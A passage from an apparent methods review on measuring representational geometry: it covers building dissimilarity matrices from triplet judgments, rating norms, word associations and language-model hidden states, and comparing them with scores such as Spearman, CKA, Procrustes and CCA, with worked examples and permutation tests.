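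Larger sets also need far more trials. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* covered all 14,190 triplets of 45 objects by dividing them into 43 groups of 330, one group per participant. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) used 190 objects, which form 1,125,180 triplets, and collected between 17,170 and 29,750 trials for each of six versions of the task. Each trial includes three pairs, so each pair appeared about three to five times on average. A pair that appears three times can only have a dissimilarity of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. In the worst case, 7.89% of the pairs never appeared, and the researchers estimated the missing values from the rest of the geometry.

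The six versions came from asking three questions about both pictures and words. Some participants judged appearance, some judged concept and function, and others judged which objects they would find together. In one training example, a parrot and a chick are conceptually similar because both are birds, but the chick and a tractor go together on a farm. The closest pair can therefore depend on the instructions. Switching between pictures and words made less difference than changing the question, and the picture and word RDMs for the same question correlated strongly.

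A pair's dissimilarity also depends on the other items in the set. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. The dissimilarity is an average over all such contexts, so adding more metals would probably make chrome and moonstone more dissimilar, even if nobody saw either material differently.

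For very large sets, researchers fit a model to the choices instead of counting them. The best-known dataset of this kind uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 online participants, less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion required for a full set.

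Their model is an embedding, which gives each object a list of weights on a set of dimensions. No weight is negative, and the fitting procedure favours weights of zero. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. The probability that people match objects *i* and *j* when the third object is *k* is

exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "tool", and dog and cat both have weights (2, 0) while hammer has (0, 2). The similarity is 4 for dog and cat and 0 for the other two pairs. The model predicts that people will match dog with cat 54.6/(54.6 + 1 + 1) = 96% of the time. In practice, a program starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Researchers interpret and name the dimensions afterwards. They can use the weights to calculate a dissimilarity for any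 pair, including pairs that no participant saw.

The final THINGS embedding had 66 dimensions and predicted 64.1% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Disagreement between people limits any model of the average person to about 68%, so the embedding came close to the best possible. Individuals agreed with their own earlier answers more often, which puts the limit for a model of one person at about 86%, although this may be too high because they saw the same triplet again after only 16 to 20 others. The average geometry therefore hides real differences between people. It also depends on the photograph that represents each object.

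An earlier version based on 1.46 million choices had predicted new choices just as well, but the extra data improved predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles for seven of eight independent datasets. Fitting smaller sets can still take many choices. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* used 1,252,704 choices to fit an embedding for 768 videos.

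### Distances between rating profiles

Asking about one item at a time is much cheaper. The table shows how many answers each method needs to cover every case once.

| Items | Similarity ratings of all pairs | Odd-one-out choices for all triplets | Ratings of each item on 11 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 990 | 14,190 | 495 |
| 190 | 17,955 | 1,125,180 | 2,090 |
| 1,854 | 1,717,731 | 1,060,412,604 | 20,394 |

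This efficiency allowed researchers to cover most of an adult's English vocabulary. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) collected ratings of 39,707 words on 11 scales from 0 to 5. On six scales, participants rated how much they experience what the word refers to through touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body. On the other five, they rated how much they experience it through actions of the hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, torso, and the rest of the head. The study had 3,500 participants, and each word's scores are averages across about 18 raters for the senses and 19 for the actions. Rating a list of 58 words took 15 to 18 minutes, and payments came to roughly $80,000.

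Wingfield and Connell used these profiles to calculate distances for more than 788 million pairs of words. They chose the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two profiles:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σₖ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / √(Σₖ *a*ₖ² · Σₖ *b*ₖ²)

The cosine is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions, whatever their overall strength, and 0 when they have nothing in common. The correlation used in the correlation distance is the same as the cosine, except that each profile's average is subtracted first.

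Rating profiles capture only the differences that their scales measure. The Lancaster distance between "hyphen" and "colorfast" is just 0.002, presumably because people experience both mainly by sight and the norms have no scale that separates punctuation from dyes. Wingfield and Connell acknowledge that the distances also miss thematic links, such as the one between bees and honey.

The range of each scale also affects the dissimilarities. Suppose people rate animals from 0 to 10 for size and tameness, and the scores are (1, 9) for a hamster, (6, 9) for a dog and (7, 1) for a wolf. The squared Euclidean distance is 25 between dog and hamster and 65 between dog and wolf. If the size scale ran from 0 to 100 instead, the distances would be 2,500 and 164, and the dog would be closer to the wolf. Dropping tameness from the questionnaire would also put the dog closer to the wolf.

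Researchers can divide each scale by its standard deviation to equalise their spread, but this also changes how much each scale counts. In the Lancaster norms, the standard deviation is 0.90 for vision and 0.62 for smell, so a one-point difference in smell would count about one and a half times as much as one in vision. Correlated scales create a further imbalance. Foods tend to score high on both taste and smell, so the distance counts much of this information twice. Wingfield and Connell also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which removes such correlations, but the cosine distance predicted people's similarity judgments better. They take this as evidence that the correlations reflect how people judge similarity.

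*Words and Worlds Both* calculated separate distances from the six sensory scales and the five action scales, and both sets correlated highly with the distances based on all 11. The geometry is therefore fairly robust to removing some scales, but this test cannot show whether adding scales for qualities the norms omit, such as danger or usefulness, would change it.

The Lancaster norms also give each word a single profile, even if it has several meanings, as "saw" does. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* avoids this problem by collecting sensorimotor ratings of ambiguous words in context.

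### Counting word associations

In a free-association study, people see a cue word and write the first words that come to mind, so the researcher does not choose any rating scales. The largest collection is Small World of Words, an online project in which volunteers give up to three responses to each cue. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) reports about 3.6 million English responses to more than 12,000 cues.

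Researchers arrange the responses in a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. Each entry is the number of times people gave that response to that cue. Two cues are similar if they evoke similar responses, even if neither evokes the other. Spelling matters because two spellings of one word would make two columns. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, corrected responses with a spell checker, Wikipedia article titles and language models.

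Some responses, such as "money", are common across many cues, so two cues that share one may have little else in common. To reduce the influence of such responses, researchers replace the counts with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). For cue *i* and response *j*,

PPMI(*i*, *j*) = max(0, log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))])

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the proportion of all responses in the table that are response *j* to cue *i*, *P*(*i*) is the proportion that belong to cue *i*, and *P*(*j*) is the proportion that are response *j*. The fraction compares the observed count with the count one would expect if every cue evoked the same mixture of responses. Responses that are no more frequent than expected get a score of zero.

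Suppose each of four cues receives ten responses:

| Cue | pet | fur | tool | wood | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| cat | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The cosine between the raw counts for dog and hammer is 16/36 = 0.44, entirely because of "house". "House" makes up 16 of the 40 responses, so its expected count for each cue is 10 × 16/40 = 4. Its actual count is also 4 for every cue, so its weight is always log(4/4) = 0. "Pet" occurs six times, so its expected count for dog is 1.5, and its weight is log(4/1.5) = 0.98. The weight of "fur" for dog is log(2/1.5) = 0.29. For cat, the two weights are swapped. With these weights, the cosine between dog and hammer falls to 0, while that between dog and cat falls from 0.89 to 0.54.

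Real tables are much emptier. After cleaning, the German data contain 868,814 responses to 5,877 cues and include 85,227 different response words. The table therefore has about 501 million cells, at least 99.8% of which are zero. In both the German and the English data, about 57% of the different response words occur only once, so they cannot match anything in another row.

This sparseness makes the similarities noisy. Suppose two cues evoke exactly the same associations, and people give 150 responses to each, drawn at random from 1,000 equally likely words. The true cosine is 1, but the two rows will share few words, so the cosine between the raw counts will be only about 0.13. In another sample it might be 0.10 or 0.16, so chance could easily change which pairs look closest. With only 20 possible words, the expected cosine would be 0.89. Real associations lie between these extremes, since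 most cues have a few very common responses and many rare ones.

PPMI can make the problem worse by giving rare responses too much weight. For a German cue with 150 responses, a word that occurs nowhere else in the data gets a weight of about 8.7. A word that people gave ten times to this cue and 100 times overall gets only 6.4, although it is much better evidence of what the cue evokes. The unique word also lengthens the cue's vector without matching anything in the other vectors, which lowers its cosine with every other cue.

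One remedy is to drop rare responses, and another is singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces the thousands of columns with a few hundred weighted mixtures that reproduce the table as closely as possible. If "puppy" and "pup" tend to follow the same cues, they contribute to the same mixtures, so a cue that evokes one can resemble a cue that evokes the other. Aeschbach and colleagues used SVD to reduce the German table to 300 columns, then compared the cosines with six sets of human relatedness ratings. The average correlation was 0.73, the highest of the four versions they tried.

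Researchers can also avoid sparse tables by limiting the possible answers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a free-association task and a forced-choice task using the same 5,000 nouns. Each forced-choice trial presented a cue with 16 candidate words, and the model picked the two most closely related to the cue. Covering every other noun took 313 trials per cue. Different cues therefore share many more columns than in free association. The researchers believe this is why the forced-choice similarities matched the models' hidden states more closely. The forced-choice task requires 1.565 million trials per model, far more than most researchers could ask of people.

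### Choosing a hidden state

Older language technology represents each word with a static vector, so "saw" has the same vector in every sentence. The fastText model, for example, stores 300 numbers for each word, learned from the word's uses across a huge body of text.

A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each token. Each layer then revises this vector using information from other tokens, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. A word therefore has a different hidden state at every layer and in every context. The eight models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied have 28 to 42 layers and between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. A researcher who wants one response pattern per word must decide how to obtain it.

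Researchers have to choose which layer to use. Schiekiera and colleagues analysed every layer except layer 0, which holds token vectors that do not yet depend on context. These vectors tend to reflect the identity of the written word more than its meaning.

Another decision is what text to put around the word. The researchers tried four options, which were 50 ordinary sentences from the web, a question asking what the word means, and the instructions for each of the two association tasks. For the web sentences, they averaged the 50 hidden states. This gives one vector per word, like a static vector, but it can blend different meanings. If "saw" had the hidden state (4, 0) as a tool and (0, 4) as a verb, averaging equal numbers of each would give (2, 2), which represents neither use. The question about meaning avoids averaging but doesn't indicate which sense is intended. In models of this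 type, a token's hidden state can reflect only the text before it, not the text after it. In "She saw the dog", the hidden state for "saw" can reflect "She" but not "dog".

A 32-layer model with four kinds of context already gives 128 possible RDMs for the same words. The choices of layer and context also interact, since the layers that best matched the models' forced-choice answers were much later in the network for the averaged sentences than for the other contexts.

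A model may split a word into several tokens, such as "grasp" and "able" for "graspable", so researchers must also choose which hidden states to use. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a word. An alternative is to use only the last token's state, because the model computes the state for "grasp" before it processes "able". Averaging includes every part of the word but gives states computed from incomplete information the same weight as the last one.

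### Subtracting the shared component

Hidden states often have a large component in common, so they all point in roughly the same direction and every cosine is high. Suppose three words have these hidden states:

- dog: (20, 2, 1)
- cat: (20, 1, 2)
- hammer: (20, −3, −3)

The cosine is 0.998 between dog and cat and 0.95 between dog and hammer. All three words look almost identical because the first coordinate, which does not distinguish them, dominates the calculation.

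The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the words' average vector from each word's vector. Here the average is (20, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (0, −3, −3). The cosine is now 0.80 between dog and cat and −0.95 between dog and hammer. Mean-centring doesn't change Euclidean distances, and neither does subtracting the average response to all pictures from brain recordings.

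Schiekiera and colleagues centred the vectors separately for each model, layer and type of context. They tested how well they could predict the hidden-state similarities of new words from other measures, including static vectors, other models' hidden states and the model's own associations. On average, these measures explained 58.7% of the variance with centring and 50.3% without it. This suggests that centring brings out structure that the hidden states share with the other measures, although the result does not prove that the centred geometry is closer to the one the model uses.

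Centring also makes each cosine depend on the other items in the set. If the study included only dog and cat, their average would be (20, 1.5, 1.5) and the centred vectors would be (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). Their cosine would be −1, rather than the 0.80 found with hammer included. In an all-animal set, centring would likewise remove much of what animals have in common. Researchers can therefore compare centred cosines from two studies directly only if the same average was subtracted in both.

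The Lancaster profiles also have a shared component. No rating can be negative, and most words score fairly high on vision and head movement, which average 2.90 and 2.28. Most profiles therefore point in similar directions, and the average cosine distance between two words is only 0.195.

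## Scoring the agreement between two matrices

Once each system has an RDM, a second formula, the RDM comparator, turns the two tables into one score. Spearman's correlation gave 0.83 for the voxels and ratings of dog, cat, hammer and saw. Other common comparators give scores from 0.67 to 1 for the same data because they weight the differences between items differently.

### Cosine, Pearson and rank correlation

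Let *u* and *v* be the lists of entries above the diagonals of the two RDMs. The simplest comparator is the cosine between them, calculated as for the Lancaster rating profiles but with one value for each pair of items. Multiplying every distance in one system by 10 leaves the cosine unchanged, but the zero point matters. The cosine is 1 only if the two lists are proportional, which requires items that coincide in one system to coincide in the other. The cosine for the four words is 0.98, but two lists of positive numbers often have a high cosine. For example, the rating distances have a cosine of 0.81 with a table in which all four words are equally far apart. Noise that adds the same amount to every distance also makes any two RDMs look more alike, so the cosine suits only cross-validated or noise-free dissimilarities.

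Pearson's correlation subtracts the average distance from each list before taking the cosine. Adding a constant to every distance then makes no difference, which removes the bias from noise that affects all items equally. For the four words, the correlation is 0.94. However, subtracting the average also discards the zero point of the distances. If one model puts items 1 unit apart within a category and 2 units apart between categories, and another uses 1 and 10, Pearson's correlation cannot distinguish them. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated a choice between models like these, and Pearson's correlation did no better than chance.

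It also fails when the noise is uneven. In another of their simulations, the data were pure noise, correlated at 0.15 between neighbouring items. Pearson's correlation on ordinary distances assigned about 77% of the datasets to a model that grouped some of those neighbours together. The cosine on cross-validated distances selected each model half the time.

Spearman's correlation compares the ranks of the distances, so it does not assume that the two sets of distances are linearly related. Squaring all the distances in one system, or taking their logarithms, does not change the correlation. It is a sensible choice when a model predicts only which pairs should be closer than others.

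Spearman's correlation can favour models that predict tied distances. Suppose a model only separates animals from tools, with a distance of 0 within each category and 1 between them. Spearman's correlation gives tied entries their average rank, and the model scores 0.83 against the voxels. The ratings score the same, although the model gives no order for the four animal–tool pairs. The usual formula divides by the spread of the model's ranks, and ties raise the score by reducing that spread. A tie-corrected version, ρₐ, is the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. It lowers the model's score to 0.69 and leaves the ratings at 0.83. Kendall's τₐ also avoids favouring ties. It takes every pair of distances, counts those in the same order in both RDMs, subtracts the number in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs.

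### Distances that share an item

These comparators treat each entry of an RDM as separate evidence, but noise in the measured pattern for dog changes the distances from dog to cat, hammer and saw together. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated that two squared distances with an item in common have a correlation of 0.25 when the true distances are zero and the noise is independent and equal across items. The dog–cat and dog–hammer differences both contain the noise of dog, which contributes half the variance of each. The differences therefore correlate at 0.5, and their squares at 0.5² = 0.25. Dog–cat and hammer–saw have no item in common, so their errors are uncorrelated.

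As a result, some features of an RDM are much less certain than others. The average of all the distances is the least certain, because the noise in every item affects it. With *n* items, its error variance is *n* times that of the most reliable features, and the factor is *n*/2 for features that reflect how far a single item lies from all the rest. An ordinary cosine still gives every feature the same weight.

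The remedy is to whiten the distances, much as researchers whiten voxels. Let *V* be the covariance matrix of the errors, with a row and a column for each pair of items. The whitened cosine is

*u*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*v* / √(*u*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*u* · *v*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*v*)

and subtracting the average distances first gives a whitened Pearson correlation. *V* strictly depends on the true distances, which nobody knows, so Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate it as if they were all zero. They tested this shortcut by simulating data for three published fMRI designs, two with finger movements (5 and 31 of them) and one with 92 pictures. Whitening substantially increased how often the comparison picked the model that had generated the data, in many cases almost to the theoretical maximum. The advantage grew with the number of items.

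Most models have a whitened cosine close to 1, so the score is hard to interpret on its own. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing it with the score of a model in which all items are equally far apart.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often compare tables of inner products, using a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith and colleagues popularised it for neural networks in 2019. The calculation starts by subtracting each unit's average across the items. For every pair of items, it then multiplies the two patterns unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives a square table *K* for one system and *L* for the other, and the score is the cosine between the complete tables, including their diagonals:

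CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

This is linear CKA, which is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when no unit in one system correlates with any unit in the other. Other versions replace the inner product with a different measure of similarity (a kernel).

In the four-word example, the centred voxel patterns are (0.75, −2, 0.5) for dog and (−1.25, 1, −0.5) for hammer. Their inner product is −3.19, while dog's with itself is 4.81 and hammer's with itself is 2.81. The squared distance between them follows from these three numbers:

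*d*ᵢⱼ = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ = 4.81 + 2.81 + 6.38 = 14

which is the entry in the RDM. The calculation also works in reverse. If *d̄*ᵢ is the average of row *i* of the RDM, including the zero on the diagonal, and *d̄* is the average of the whole table, then

*K*ᵢⱼ = −½(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̄*ᵢ − *d̄*ⱼ + *d̄*) = −½(14 − 8.25 − 6.25 + 6.88) = −3.19

Squared distances and centred inner products therefore contain the same information. A plain cosine weights that information differently in the two tables, but Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that whitening, a correction for measurement noise, removes this difference. If the noise is independent and equal across items, the whitened cosine between ordinary squared distances equals linear CKA, a similarity score from machine learning. For the four words, both are 0.98.

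Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, reached the same result without assumptions about noise. CKA is the cosine between the two RDMs after their row and column averages are subtracted, as in the formula above. A later version, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025), extends this to other kernels. With the popular kernel exp(−*d*/ℓ), where *d* is the squared distance and ℓ sets the scale, CKA amounts to RSA with distances of 2 − 2exp(−*d*/ℓ). These distances level off as items move apart, so pairs that are far apart and pairs that are very far apart get nearly the same value.

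Pearson's correlation also centres the distances, but it subtracts one average from the whole list instead of a separate average for each row and column. The two kinds of centring can give quite different results. Suppose one system places items A, B and C on a line at −1, 1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances for AB, AC and BC are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair furthest apart in one system coincides in the other. Linear CKA is 0, because the two sets of positions are uncorrelated. The plain cosine, which skips centring, is ⅓, and Williams reports that it can't be lower for three items in a plane. Williams considers this inflated score a reason to centre RDMs but leaves open whether researchers should always do so.

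### Aligned shapes and shared neighbours

Procrustes analysis compares the arrangements of points directly. It centres both tables, scales them to the same overall size, and finds the rotation or reflection that brings the items in one system as close as possible to the same items in the other. If one system has fewer units, columns of zeros are added to its table. The cosine between the aligned tables is 0.96 for the four words.

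The angle with this cosine is called a shape distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so two systems that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other, which helps when grouping many networks. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, convert the angle to a score between 0 and 1. On that scale, the same alignment scores 0.81.

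Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) permits stretching and shearing as well as rotation. It finds weighted mixtures of units in one system that correlate as strongly as possible with mixtures in the other. The score is the average of these correlations.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local score that compares the lists of each item's *k* closest items in the two systems. The Jaccard version, included in the *ReSi* benchmark of similarity measures (2024), divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one, then averages over items. In both the voxels and the ratings, dog and cat are each other's nearest words, as are hammer and saw, so the score with *k* = 1 is 1. With *k* = 2 it falls to 0.67, because the second-closest word to both dog and cat is hammer in the voxels but saw in the ratings.

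Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, explain why neighbourhoods might matter more than exact distances. Once a brain can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart brings no benefit, so large distances may vary arbitrarily between individuals. Very small distances are mostly noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte therefore propose setting distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and scaling those in between linearly. If the thresholds nearly coincide, the matrix records only which stimuli are neighbours. In fMRI data and simulated networks, the transformed distances worked about as well as ordinary RDMs for identifying corresponding brain regions and layers.

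Local and global scores can still disagree. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared the hidden states of the language model DeepSeek-V3 for English texts and their Italian translations. CKA and neighbour overlap peaked together in the middle layers, but CKA was almost always much higher. When the states of the last 20 tokens were joined into one long vector, CKA was also very high in the earliest layers, but neighbour overlap was not.

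### Why the values are not interchangeable

The table gives all these scores for the four words, first with the correct labels and then with cat and hammer swapped in the ratings.

| Score | Correct labels | Cat and hammer swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| Pearson, squared distances | 0.94 | −0.31 |
| Cosine, squared distances | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes, cosine | 0.96 | 0.36 |
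| Procrustes, rescaled angle | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A CKA of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83 can describe the same data, so the higher score does not show a closer match. Researchers may also use the same method name for different formulas. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), the "RSA" score is a Spearman correlation between RDMs. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, use the same name for a Pearson correlation between tables of correlation distances. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages, including at least 12 variants of CKA.

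The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference with real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored the same fMRI data with Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and CKA. Across brain areas, the Pearson results correlated at 0.99 with the Spearman results and at 0.91 with the CKA results. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region that responds to objects and relatively lower scores to early visual cortex.

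### What each score ignores

Many of the differences come from which changes leave each score the same. In the next table, "yes" means that making the change to one system does not affect the score.

| Score | Reorder the units | Rotate the space | Scale all values equally | Apply any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | yes | no |
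| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Correlation distance is sensitive to rotation because it subtracts each pattern's average over the units, which a rotation can change. Papers often describe RSA in general as unaffected by rotation, without mentioning this exception.

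Each row implies a definition of what counts as the same representation. Suppose one neuron responds only to animals and another only to tools, so the patterns are (1, 0) for animals and (0, 1) for tools. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both categories. The distance between the patterns is the same, and a decoder that can take any weighted sum of the neurons could still extract the same information. Choosing CKA therefore means ignoring the tuning of single neurons, whereas scores that match individual units, such as soft matching, take it into account.

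Ignoring every invertible linear map is a much stronger assumption, because it treats a faint difference between items as equivalent to a large one if a weighted sum could recover the faint one. With four words and three voxels, stretching and shearing the voxel axes can put the words at equal distances from one another, or in nearly any other arrangement. A weighted sum of the three voxels can reproduce any rating of the four words perfectly, which is why CCA scored 1 even with the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues left two CCA-based scores out of their brain analysis because the large number of voxels relative to pictures had inflated the results.

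Cloos and colleagues describe choosing a measure as deciding what one cares about in the two systems. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make these choices easier to compare by interpreting CKA, CCA and Procrustes in terms of what linear decoders can read out of each system.

CKA can also be low for systems that do the same job. If a network contains 100 copies of one unit, the copies add no information, but they multiply that unit's contribution to every squared distance by 100. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that scaling and duplicating features can bring linear CKA close to zero even when two networks compute the same function.

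### How a few items or directions can dominate CKA

CKA gives extra weight to the directions in which the items vary most. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component, that is, one of the perpendicular directions that together account for all the variance. If λᵢ is the variance along component *i*, replacing component *k* leaves scores of approximately

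CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² and Procrustes cosine ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Suppose a system has two components with variances of 90 and 10. Destroying the smaller one reduces the Procrustes cosine to 0.90 but CKA only to 8,100/8,200, or about 0.99. If the large component separates animals from tools and the small one separates dogs from cats, a model that cannot tell dogs from cats would still have a nearly perfect CKA.

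To see whether this happens with brain recordings, Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys. At each step they checked whether a decoder could recover task variables, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion. For one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings. A rescaled Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to recover most of the information for one dataset, but another required more than 0.8. When they adjusted both scores together for one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA but not the reverse, so Procrustes was the stricter test there.

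A single item can also dominate the CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA is sensitive to outliers. In one case, described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they moved one item in one of two identical copies of a representation. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes in both copies remained equally easy to separate. For example, if 101 items are all equally far apart in both systems, the formula gives a CKA of 1. As one item in one system moves further away, CKA approaches 1/√100 = 0.1, even though only 100 of the 5,050 distances have changed.

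An outlier that both systems share has the opposite effect and raises the score. In some very deep or wide image classifiers, many consecutive layers have CKA values close to 1 with one another, which suggests that they represent images in the same way. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that a single principal component accounts for much of the variance in these layers, and that removing it nearly eliminates the pattern. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced the component to a few images that produced extremely large activations and dominated all of these layers. The high CKA therefore depended heavily on how the layers represented those few images.

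Language models are especially prone to this problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance, whereas models like Llama need hundreds. The extreme values often belong to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine of about 1, so it left out the first position. Mean-centring would not fully solve this, because averaging dilutes the first token more in longer texts, and items would still differ because of their length. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five hidden-state coordinates with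 the highest variance before calculating CKA. Comparing the scores with and without such coordinates shows how much of the agreement depends on them.

### Which scores agree with functional similarity

Two networks are functionally similar if they support the same behaviour, however they arrange the items internally. A common test is model stitching, in which researchers feed the hidden activations of one network into the later layers of another through a small fitted map and measure how well the combined network performs. Another is to damage a network and check whether a similarity score falls along with the network's accuracy. The 2023 survey reports that when researchers varied the random seed, removed principal components or used unfamiliar inputs, Procrustes generally tracked changes in accuracy better than CKA or a weighted form of CCA. When other researchers deleted neurons, Procrustes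 and CKA both tracked accuracy better than CCA.

CKA has since had mixed results in stitching experiments. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tested image classifiers on ordinary pictures and on pictures generated to look the same to one of the two networks. On the generated pictures, CKA could differ greatly from the stitching result.

The largest of these tests gives more favourable results. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For the simpler, fully connected networks, they measured how accurately one layer could be reconstructed from another using a rotation and uniform scaling. CKA predicted this accuracy best, with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.94, followed by RSA with 0.91 and SVCCA, a form of CCA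 that first discards low-variance directions, with 0.65. This supports using CKA and RSA to measure geometry, although reconstruction accuracy is not a measure of function.

Almudévar and Ortega used stitching to test function separately. When one layer could reconstruct another almost perfectly, the stitched network nearly always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with poor reconstruction also kept that much accuracy, because a classifier needs only the information relevant to its task, and two layers can differ in everything else. So a high geometric score is good evidence that two layers function similarly, but a low score is weak evidence that they function differently. All the networks were supervised image classifiers, and each pair had the same type of architecture, so the result may not hold for language models.

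Wu and colleagues instead judged each score by how well it separates families of networks with different architectures or training methods. They compared 35 vision models and calculated *d*′, the difference between average similarity within families and average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 2.96 and linear prediction of one model's units from another's 2.09. Two versions of CCA scored lowest, at 1.55 and 1.02. Among the scores that fit a map between models, those with more flexible maps separated the families less well. This may mean that flexible scores miss real differences, or that the families contain much the same linearly readable information and differ mainly in geometry. Wu and colleagues leave the question open. They found a similar order in fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, where stricter scores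 better separated visual areas across four people.

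## Testing a match against chance and against noise

The voxels and ratings of dog, cat, hammer and saw agree with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. With only four words, this could easily be luck. Even a perfect model may score far below 1 if the data are noisy. To interpret a score, researchers need to know what unrelated systems and the best possible model would each score on the same items.

### Shuffling the item labels

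An RDM for 92 pictures has 4,186 entries, but these come from only 92 independent items, so the 91 distances from any one picture share its noise. The standard significance test for a correlation treats every entry as a separate observation. With 4,186 observations, a correlation of 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level, whereas with 92 it would have to be about 0.17. The correct threshold for an RDM depends on how strongly the distances vary together, so neither value is right.

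A permutation test avoids this problem. The researcher randomly reassigns the item labels in one RDM, moving whole rows and columns together. This preserves the RDM's geometry, but its items no longer correspond to those in the other RDM. Shuffling individual entries would break up the geometry and again treat the distances as independent. The *p*-value is the proportion of all pairings, including the true one, that match at least as well as the true pairing.

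Four words allow 24 pairings. The true one scores 0.83, but two wrong ones score 0.94. One is the earlier swap of hammer and saw. The other pairs the voxel patterns of dog, cat, hammer and saw with the ratings of hammer, saw, cat and dog, and scores highly because both tables contain two tight clusters. Three of the 24 pairings therefore score at least 0.83, so *p* is 3/24, or 0.125. Treating the six distances as independent would give 720 equally likely orders, 21 of which score at least 0.83. The *p*-value would then be 0.029, and the match would wrongly appear significant.

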